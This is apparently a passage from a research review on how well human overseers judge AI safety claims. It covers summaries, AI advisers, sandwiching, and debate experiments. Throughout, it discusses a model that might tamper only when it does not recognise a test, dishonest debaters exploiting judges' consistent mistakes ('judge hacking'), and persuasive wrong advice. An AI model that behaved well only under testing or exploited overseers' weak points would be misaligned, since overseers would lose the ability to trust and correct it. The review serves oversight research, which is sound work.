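Bogucka and colleagues conclude that cards help people identify and think about risks better than full reports do. One possible reason, from cognitive load theory, is that readers who need less effort to find and connect facts have more left for judging them. The better emails fit this explanation, but copying from the card could also explain them.

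Anik and Bunt (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* and recommend detailed explanations. Their 32 participants judged AI systems using either summaries or detailed explanations of the training data. Participants reported more trust and better understanding with the detailed explanations, and preferred them even though they took more mental effort.

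Anik and Bunt (2026) interpret the same results more cautiously in a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. They suspect that detailed explanations may have made people overestimate how much they understood. Participants read some parts and overlooked others, perhaps favouring whatever supported their first impression. Summaries sometimes left people doubtful, which could be a problem or an appropriate response to having too little information. The researchers also tried to score the accuracy of people's criticisms, but found this difficult because participants drew different, defensible conclusions from the same facts.

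Neither side has measured discrimination, so the dispute remains open. Much depends on how often summaries include the weakest step in an argument. Suppose readers of a full report notice that step with probability *f*. A summary mentions it with probability *m*, and readers who see it there notice its importance with probability *s*. If readers can't notice what the summary omits, the summary helps them catch weak arguments only when:

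*m* × *s* > *f*

A summary can be much easier to judge than a full report and still leave overseers worse off, because it may omit weak steps. If, to use invented figures, readers notice 20% of the weak steps in a full report and 60% of those in a summary, the summary is better only if it includes more than a third of the report's weak steps. A full comparison would also count how often readers object to sound arguments.

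In the Impact Assessment Card trial, the card was shorter than the report but covered the same content, so the trial can't show what happens when the writer leaves out something important. The developer usually chooses what a summary includes, and has a reason to leave out the weakest step. The easiness effect could make this worse by giving readers of a simple summary more confidence in their own judgement.

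A language model writes the benchmark descriptions behind Evaluation Cards, and a separate step checks them for factual accuracy but not completeness. An accurate description can therefore pass even if it omits the most important limitation.

### Layered documents

A developer could provide both brevity and detail by linking a short summary to fuller evidence. The Impact Assessment Card has a code that readers can scan to open the full report, and Bogucka and colleagues don't regard the card as a replacement for that report. Gilbert, Adler and colleagues, writing about medical AI in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, argue that model cards and "nutrition labels" need links to deeper layers of open, detailed information. They also want developers to improve these formats by testing them on users.

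Anik and Bunt tested layering in their experiment with 32 people. Some participants saw all the information at once, while others revealed it as they went. Layering made people feel they had learned more, but it didn't reliably reduce their mental effort or change how much they trusted the system. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a web page about the experiment, reports instead that layering kept mental effort close to the level seen with the summaries and led to the best criticisms. The published paper is the better source, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

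Layering also depends on readers opening the right layer. An overseer who sees "300 tests, no tampering" at the top has little reason to look for a caveat underneath, just as people in the question-and-answer experiment did not ask about problems they didn't suspect. The developer could truthfully say it had disclosed the caveat, even if hardly anyone read it.

The top layer therefore needs to contain the strongest known reason to doubt the claim. The "main caveat" field in Evaluation Cards does something similar for benchmarks. For the monitoring claim, the caveat about recognising tests belongs at the top, while the test records can stay in a lower layer. An outside reviewer could choose the caveat, because the developer has an incentive to pick a milder one.

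## Experiments that give reviewers AI advice or explanations

An overseer who has no outside reviewer to point out the main caveat could ask an AI model to look for it. The risk is over-reliance, or accepting the model's output when it is wrong. Overseers could avoid this by rejecting everything the model suggests, but they would also reject its correct advice, so experiments need to report separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice.

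### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test whether people can supervise a model that is better at a task than they are. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. Non-experts who couldn't do the task alone work with the model using the method being tested, and experts supply the standard for judging the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a model, and doctors would score it. According to *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the measure of success is the gap between what non-experts achieve by supervising the model and what experts achieve.

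Researchers could test how well lay people judge safety claims in the same way, by giving them an AI adviser and comparing their verdicts with specialists' verdicts. This works only for claims that specialists can judge reliably.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, in which people chatted with a language model to answer difficult multiple-choice questions. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that people had too little time to read in full. People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

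In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging explanation. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

That strategy can score higher than the model alone even if nobody notices any of the model's mistakes. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model gets 75% right both on those questions and on the rest. Together they score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer.

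The message counts are only weak evidence for this, because people may also talk longer about questions they find hard. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference, so something else probably explains those gains.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few people would know the answers to. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers, covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned GPT-3.5, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and suggested ways to catch its mistakes. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each participant's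 four questions.

Half the participants also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All participants, before using the model | 55% |
| Participants who only questioned the model | 69% |
| Participants who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

People who only questioned the model would have scored higher if they had always accepted its answer. People who read both arguments came close to the model's score, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

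Participants answered correctly 71% of the time on average. When the model's answer was wrong, they reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%), so they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was right.

Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had got the question wrong beforehand. In four others, people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, about a fifth of all the questions the model had got wrong, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

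Talking to the model made people more confident in its answer, whether or not the answer was right. The average increase would take someone from 50% confidence to about 82% if the answer was right and 69% if it was wrong, so people had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Reading arguments for both answers reduced this effect. Among people who read them, the average increase would take someone from 50% to about 74%, compared with 83% among people who had not. Those who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

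People who had not read the arguments had better Brier scores, which penalise confident mistakes. They trusted the model more, and it was right three times out of four. The same trust in a less reliable model would have given them worse scores.

### Researching the answer online

Seven minutes with a chatbot allows only a brief review, so Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources in their main experiment. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, people read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI. Half the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

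The extra help made no overall difference. People who searched freely got 74% right and those with the research questions got 73%. When GPT-4 was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate. Another ten people, who never saw GPT-4's answers, also averaged 73%. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main groups, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to show whether people do as well without AI.

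Searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. People may have found support for one claim in an answer and counted it as support for the answer's conclusion. An overseer who confirms that the developer ran 300 tests and that an expert reviewed them could make the same mistake with the monitoring claim.

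The research questions may even have made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both groups became equally confident in wrong answers, but the group with the research questions gained less confidence in right ones. Poor suggestions were part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 28 of its 72 suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

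Offering money for right answers did not remove the bias, as people still became more confident in wrong answers after searching. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions scored slightly lower than the others, at 72% against 74%. The researchers then offered the remaining 39 people $15 for every right answer and changed the instructions, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

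In a later version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the researchers caution that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far weaker than current models, which make fewer mistakes on questions like these. Someone who always accepts the model's answer would therefore score higher with a current model, but would be no better at noticing its remaining mistakes.

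The order of events in the main experiment is similar to what overseers experience, since they usually see the developer's conclusion, such as "low risk", before they examine the evidence. Recchia and colleagues point out that reviewers may be biased even if nobody tells them the model's answer, because they can guess it. For example, a reviewer who asks a capable model whether it shares its makers' goals can expect the answer to be yes.

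### Fact-checking with the evidence on the page

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to imagine that they were publishing verdicts on factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. For each of eight claims, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. People could click to open the two documents the system had based its verdict on. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

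Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation. Verdict explanations gave reasons for the system's verdict. Uncertainty explanations listed passages that agreed or conflicted and described how they affected the system's certainty. Control explanations only restated the verdict and the certainty percentage in a sentence. The system's verdict was correct for half the claims, and its certainty was above 50% for half of them.

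| Explanation | Followed correct advice | Followed incorrect advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| All participants | 73% | 36% | 38 points |

People followed correct advice about twice as often as incorrect advice, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the relative gap was smaller in the experiment with GPT-3.5, where people ended up with the model's answer about 82% of the time when it was right and up to 62% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who chose to do more research hadn't necessarily noticed a mistake, and with only eight claims, the results may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

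Participants followed 63% of the advice shown with a high certainty percentage and 47% of the advice shown with a low one. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty advice was no more likely to be correct, but participants had no way of knowing this.

People said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, the explanations in 52% and the verdict in 41%. In the control group, 83% of people opened every document, compared with only 55–57% of those given a written explanation. This suggests that some people read the explanation instead of the documents.

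Easy access probably led more people to open the documents. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to an AI system's sources. In this experiment, the documents opened on the same page, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one. Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much they improved people's decisions.

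People can read the evidence and still judge it poorly. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess from the style whether a document was reliable. Some found a document more credible because it contained statistics, although nothing showed where the figures came from.

### A trial with court cases

The most encouraging result comes from checking court files, a task that resembles reading a long safety document. When a creditor sues over a debt and the debtor doesn't respond, a US court can rule for the creditor without a contest, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check first that the papers meet a list of legal requirements. At the main trial court in Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case, and the files average about 55 pages.

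In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

The researchers then built an assistant using GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages. They tested it by randomly assigning 66 law students to work with or without it. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. If time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied.

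Average accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher with the assistant, and students spent 26% less time on each requirement. The average time works out at a little over four minutes per case with the assistant and just under six without it, so the ten-minute limit probably didn't affect most reviews. Unlike most experiments in this field, the trial also reports how often people correctly accepted and rejected cases:

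| Type of defect | Reviews of defective cases | Correct rejections without AI | Correct rejections with AI | Correct acceptances without AI | Correct acceptances with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out a judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Reduces the award | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Needs correction first | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

For defects that rule out a judgment, students with the assistant rejected more bad cases and accepted more good ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more trusting or more suspicious. But there were few defective cases, and the rise from 73% to 82% represents only one more correct rejection.

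Worledge and colleagues still found some over-reliance on the assistant. In a few cases, spread across several requirements, students accepted the assistant's mistake on a requirement that students without it had judged correctly. But students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the benefits of following its correct advice outweighed the harm.

Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences could be due to chance. This is better than the average result in a review of 106 experiments described by Recchia and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in decision tasks, while people creating content with AI tended to do better.

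Law students know more about legal documents than most overseers know about AI tests. The students also had training, a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff. The court had approved all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with serious defects, whereas students without the assistant caught most such defects. A checklist and enough time to use it may therefore help overseers even without AI.

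### AI reviews of safety cases

A reviewer of a safety case may have to judge whether the evidence supports the claim, as well as find facts. *LLMs as Judges* tested whether language models can make this judgement for safety cases in GSN, a diagram notation that links goals to evidence. The researchers converted four existing cases, three about safety and one about security, into structured prose. The systems included a drug infusion pump and part of a self-driving car.

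They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to review each case against four criteria: whether the reader can follow the argument, whether it obeys the rules of GSN, whether it is complete and clear, and whether it withstands criticism. With three kinds of instructions and five repetitions, this produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, from 1 (best) to 5.

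The models were most useful for checking the rules. When DeepSeek-R1 was given step-by-step instructions, its reviews averaged between 1.6 and 1.9 for usefulness on this criterion, where lower scores are better. They averaged between 2.7 and 3.0 for criticising the argument, which is the task overseers most need help with.

The infusion pump case uses the label G3 for two different goals. One of them, that the pump prevents overdoses, had no supporting evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini both found this gap, but Gemini wrongly added that the other G3 goal, about doses that are too small, also lacked evidence. An overseer could check what the models said about each goal by looking at the diagram, but it would be much harder to check a model's opinion that the evidence as a whole is too weak.

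The models also gave differing ratings of each safety case's quality. Agreement between their ratings ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These four models are now well behind the best, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do. The study's design would be a problem even with newer models, because the researchers had no agreed list of the flaws in each case. They therefore could not calculate what share of the flaws the models found or how many of the models' objections were mistaken. The researchers concluded that human reviewers are still needed, but no overseer used the reviews to make a decision, so the study can't show whether an AI review would help an overseer.

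### Whether explanations make checking cheaper

AI advice helped the law students more than the freelancers, possibly because an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the advice easier to check. Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant with this idea in mind, citing earlier research by Fok and Weld. A fluent account of the model's reasoning may make the advice sound better without making it easier to check. Training a model on human approval can make this worse, because people may reward wrong answers that sound convincing.

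A simple calculation shows why the cost matters. Suppose a check always reveals whether the advice is wrong. A person who cares only about their own time and losses will then check when:

time to check < chance that the advice is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice

If accepting wrong advice is as bad as losing an hour's work, it is worth spending up to 15 minutes on a check when the model is wrong one time in four, but only 36 seconds when it is wrong one time in 100. People therefore have less reason to check a better model's advice, unless checking also takes less time. Accepting an unsound safety claim could do far more harm than losing an hour's work, but much of that harm may fall on other people, so a busy overseer may still not check.

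The court trial partly supports the theory. Students saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on four requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. The assistant took them straight to the relevant passage. They saved 18% when they had to reason about who had owned the debt, and 7% when the evidence was already easy to find. Errors fell by about half or more on three of the four search requirements, and these reductions were statistically significant.

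However, the assistant alone was clearly better than unaided students on those same requirements. Students may have improved because the advice was good, not because they could check it. The trial had no group that received recommendations without quotations, so it can't separate the two explanations.

Worledge and colleagues describe another experiment that had a similar result. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting of the original text. Highlighting reduced the time they needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

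The freelancers' results also fit the theory, because GPT-4's research questions gave them more to look up instead of showing them where the answer was. The experiment with GPT-3.5 is harder to reconcile with it. People who read arguments for both answers had more to read and no independent evidence, yet they did better when the model was wrong. Being made to consider the other answer may help even when checking is no easier, so it is probably too strong to say that explanations help only when they make checking easier.

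Overseers can quickly check that a document contains a quoted statement, but this doesn't show that the statement supports the conclusion. For example, an AI adviser could recommend accepting the monitoring claim and link to the page that reports 300 tests without tampering. The overseer could confirm in seconds that the page reports this and still miss the caveat about recognising tests.

An adviser could also quote the strongest evidence against its own recommendation. The uncertainty explanations in the fact-checking experiment came closest to this, and they did not significantly improve people's decisions. But they were a poor test of the idea, because some participants found them contradictory and muddled, and the one about windmills included the fragment "expended to" as a reason for doubt.

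## Experiments in which human judges watch AI systems debate

An AI adviser may do a bad job of presenting the strongest evidence against its own recommendation. In a debate, a second adviser presents that evidence, and it wins only if the first one loses. A human judge reads both sides and picks the winner.

### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

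In one example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last disputed point, rather than compare every possible holiday.

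In theory, a judge can settle very hard questions through debate. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a million, which is too many for the judge to count. The system must also give a count for each half of the range, and if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, and the system has to split that half again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

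The monitoring claim is harder to divide into smaller questions. One adviser could argue that the model is unlikely to tamper because it never did so in 300 tests. The other could answer that the model may have recognised the tests. The first might reply that the model's written reasoning rarely mentioned being tested, and the second that a model can suspect a test without writing so. This exchange narrows the question, but the overseer still has to weigh uncertain evidence. Irving and colleagues expected human judges to struggle with arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence.

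The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. AI systems in 2018 knew less than people about most subjects, so the researchers suggested giving debaters information that the judge can't see. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels.

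In the original proposal, both systems may choose the same answer, and neither has to lie. Experimenters instead usually assign one side a wrong answer to defend. This lets them measure how often judges pick the correct answer, but not whether training by debate would make AI systems honest.

### Consultancy as the comparison

Judges might do better after a debate simply because they have heard from someone who knows more than they do. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

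Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training AI on human approval. Such training can teach a model to sound right whether or not it is. For overseers, consultancy is like reading a developer's case for its own model with nobody to challenge it. But the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and developers' safety claims aren't necessarily wrong that often, so consultancy may make a single adviser look worse than it would be in practice.

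### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. They added counterarguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges in the follow-up, who could look at the text for a few minutes and saw extracts from it, did about equally well with or without the arguments.

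Michael and colleagues then hid the text from the judges. The debaters, most of them students on New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story and could quote short passages from it. The judges saw only the arguments and these quotations, which covered 3.5% of the story in an average debate. They were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were about equally accurate with both methods.

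In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most persuasive one. Again, the judges couldn't read the story.

| Experiment | Could the judge look at the text? | Correct without advisers' arguments | Correct with consultancy | Correct with debate |
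|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Yes, briefly | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | No | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | No | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo advisers | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These results look more impressive than they are because the judges couldn't read the story. They would have learned something from almost any relevant quotation, so part of the rise from 60% to 88% comes from seeing evidence at all. Consultants could also quote the story, so the ten-point gap between consultancy and debate is a better estimate of what an opponent adds.

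An overseer's position is between these two kinds of experiment. The overseer can read the published system card, as Parrish's judges could read the text, but usually only the developer has the full test records.

Khan and colleagues used a program to check each of the debaters' quotations against the story and mark the exact matches. They point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story in which that answer was right.

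These experiments give some reason to think that debate will work better as AI advisers improve. Human consultants were better liars than GPT-4, and judges were right 74% of the time with them, compared with 80% with GPT-4. In debates, judges were right 84% of the time with human advisers and 78% with GPT-4, although the differences between human and AI advisers could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges. More persuasive advisers made these judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

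### Debates about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, and gave them claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that home-made cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

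Judges first decided whether a claim was true or false and rated their confidence. They then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which cited sources and answered their questions, before answering again. Rahman and colleagues analysed 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
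| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, but the advantages differed only because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptics somewhat better. The 4.7-point advantage could be due to chance.

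Much of debate's benefit came from judges keeping answers that were already right. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not clearly better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Among judges who were initially wrong and very confident, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

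The judges were also better calibrated after debate. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. After consultancy it was considerably worse, at 0.335.

The results also show how much depends on the quality of a single adviser. Combining the published figures, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If judges responded in the same way to a more reliable consultant, their overall accuracy would be:

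0.84 × *c* + 0.37 × (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the share of cases in which the consultant is right. The result exceeds debate's 70.1% accuracy when *c* is above about 0.7. An overseer whose consultant is right nine times in ten would make fewer mistakes overall by listening to the consultant than by watching a debate. But when the consultant is wrong, the overseer would have only a 37% chance of judging correctly, compared with about 70% after a debate. Debate is therefore most useful to an overseer who worries more about occasional bad advice than about average accuracy.

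### Judges who start with a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on less familiar subjects, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. Its five experiments had 507 participants in total, including 92 in the main debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy experiment.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues aimed for about half of each group to start with the false belief, and removed some responses at random where necessary. Each person then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for research into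 such flights and then concluded they weren't viable. The false specific statement always fitted the false general belief.

The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each made three statements of up to 100 words. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up. After reading the debate, they chose again.

| Judges' starting belief | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
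|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate changed 19 people's answers from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement was larger than the one Rahman and colleagues found.

A score of 57.6% is modest, because guessing between two answers would give 50%. We would expect the same score if 15% of the judges knew the answer and the rest guessed. With 92 judges, the margin of error puts the true score between about 47% and 67%, so they may have done no better than chance. They began below 50% because many of them held false beliefs and the wrong answers were written to match those beliefs. Much of their improvement came from overcoming this disadvantage.

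People who started with the false belief were right only 44% of the time even after the debate. Similarly, an overseer who wrongly believes that current models can't recognise tests might still accept the 300 clean results after hearing a good explanation of why models can do so.

The comparison with consultancy is also less certain than it looks in the table. A smaller share of the consultancy group began with a false belief (32 of 80, compared with 45 of 92), so that group started with higher accuracy and had less to correct. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

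Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. After debate, their average confidence rose from 58 to 68, and their accuracy also rose.

### Related questions and confident answers

An overseer who learns why one test is weak should notice the same weakness in another. In a separate experiment with 89 people, Carro and colleagues asked them after the debate about a related statement instead of the one debated. For instance, someone who had read about the American ban had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

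These judges were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as the judges who answered the original question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. It may, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the true difference between the two groups could be more than ten percentage points in either direction.

Confident judges were more often right. In Carro and colleagues' main debate experiment and their experiments with group discussion, 61.3% of all answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Khan and colleagues found a stronger link between confidence and accuracy, with 94% of the most confident answers correct. These made up about two-thirds of all answers. A board could therefore let members say they are unsure after a debate and send those cases to a specialist. But about a quarter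 of the confident answers in Carro and colleagues' experiments were wrong, so confidence alone would be a poor reason to approve a model.

### Whether the judge's mistakes limit debate

The main objection to debate is that even if both debaters argue perfectly, the result depends on whether the human judge settles the last disputed point correctly. Irving and colleagues already worried that people judge arguments by whether they agree with the conclusion, and that a judge may reject a true argument because it needs a premise they don't accept.

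A judge's average accuracy can hide how serious consistent mistakes are. Suppose an overseer settles 90% of disputed points correctly. If the mistakes are scattered at random, a dishonest debater wins about 10% of the time. But if the overseer always gets questions about test recognition wrong, a skilled debater can win by steering the argument there whenever the subject allows it. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who call this judge hacking and show that consistent mistakes could let dishonest debaters win.

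In a study of 369 participants, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that rhetorical style alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026).

Supporters of debate accept that the judge matters. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan for using debate to argue that an AI system is safe, lists good human input as one of the conditions that must hold.

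Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the judge was not always at fault. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence that a better debater might have used. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. An overseer could avoid this last mistake by always hearing at least one reply.

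Khan and colleagues also found that weak arguments from the honest side were the most common cause of wrong verdicts. Better debaters would argue the honest side more strongly, but they would also be better at finding the judge's weak points. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger, because the debaters had little practice in exploiting a particular judge.

Using an AI model as the judge doesn't clearly solve the problem. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated the human participants did better than the humans (up to 78.5% against 70.1%). In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking beforehand whether the AI critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from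 wrong ones.

### Juries as a remedy

Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges could vote. If three judges are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

When each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But when the judges are misinformed and each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

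Voting also helps less when judges make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three AI models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their errors.

Carro and colleagues estimated how well human juries would do by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combining their answers. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' answers got more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people. Most of this gain came from the debate, since the same voting rules gave poor results before it.

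Who was on the jury mattered far more than the voting rule. With votes weighted by confidence, groups were right 86% of the time after the debate if most members had started with a true belief, and 44% of the time if most had started with a false one. A board whose members all learned about AI from the same few people may share a false belief without knowing it, and adding more members from the same circle would not help.

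In another experiment, discussing the debate with others did not make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four people talked in an online chat for up to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. By contrast, discussion helped the mock jurors who had heard a lawyer attack a weak expert's methods.

Carro and colleagues also had people discuss the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

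Their experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that variety may help. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges based on different models, but not for panels of seven copies of the same model, whose accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges on the varied panels also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Nobody has shown that a varied human jury would resist a debater who had learned to exploit its members' mistakes, which is the situation juries are meant to deal with.

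### From test questions to safety claims

The questions in these experiments were about stories, COVID-19 and scientific developments, not real safety claims, and the researchers knew or believed they knew the answers. With the monitoring claim, perhaps neither adviser knows whether the model would tamper in real use. An adviser could then argue sincerely for the wrong side, and its opponent might have no evidence to expose the mistake.

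Judges in the experiments also had to decide which answer was true, whereas an overseer needs to know whether the developer's evidence supports the claim. A debate about whether the model will tamper would lead to predictions that nobody can check. Two advisers could more usefully debate whether the 300 tests would have revealed a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. They could then point to particular tests and to signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected it was being tested.

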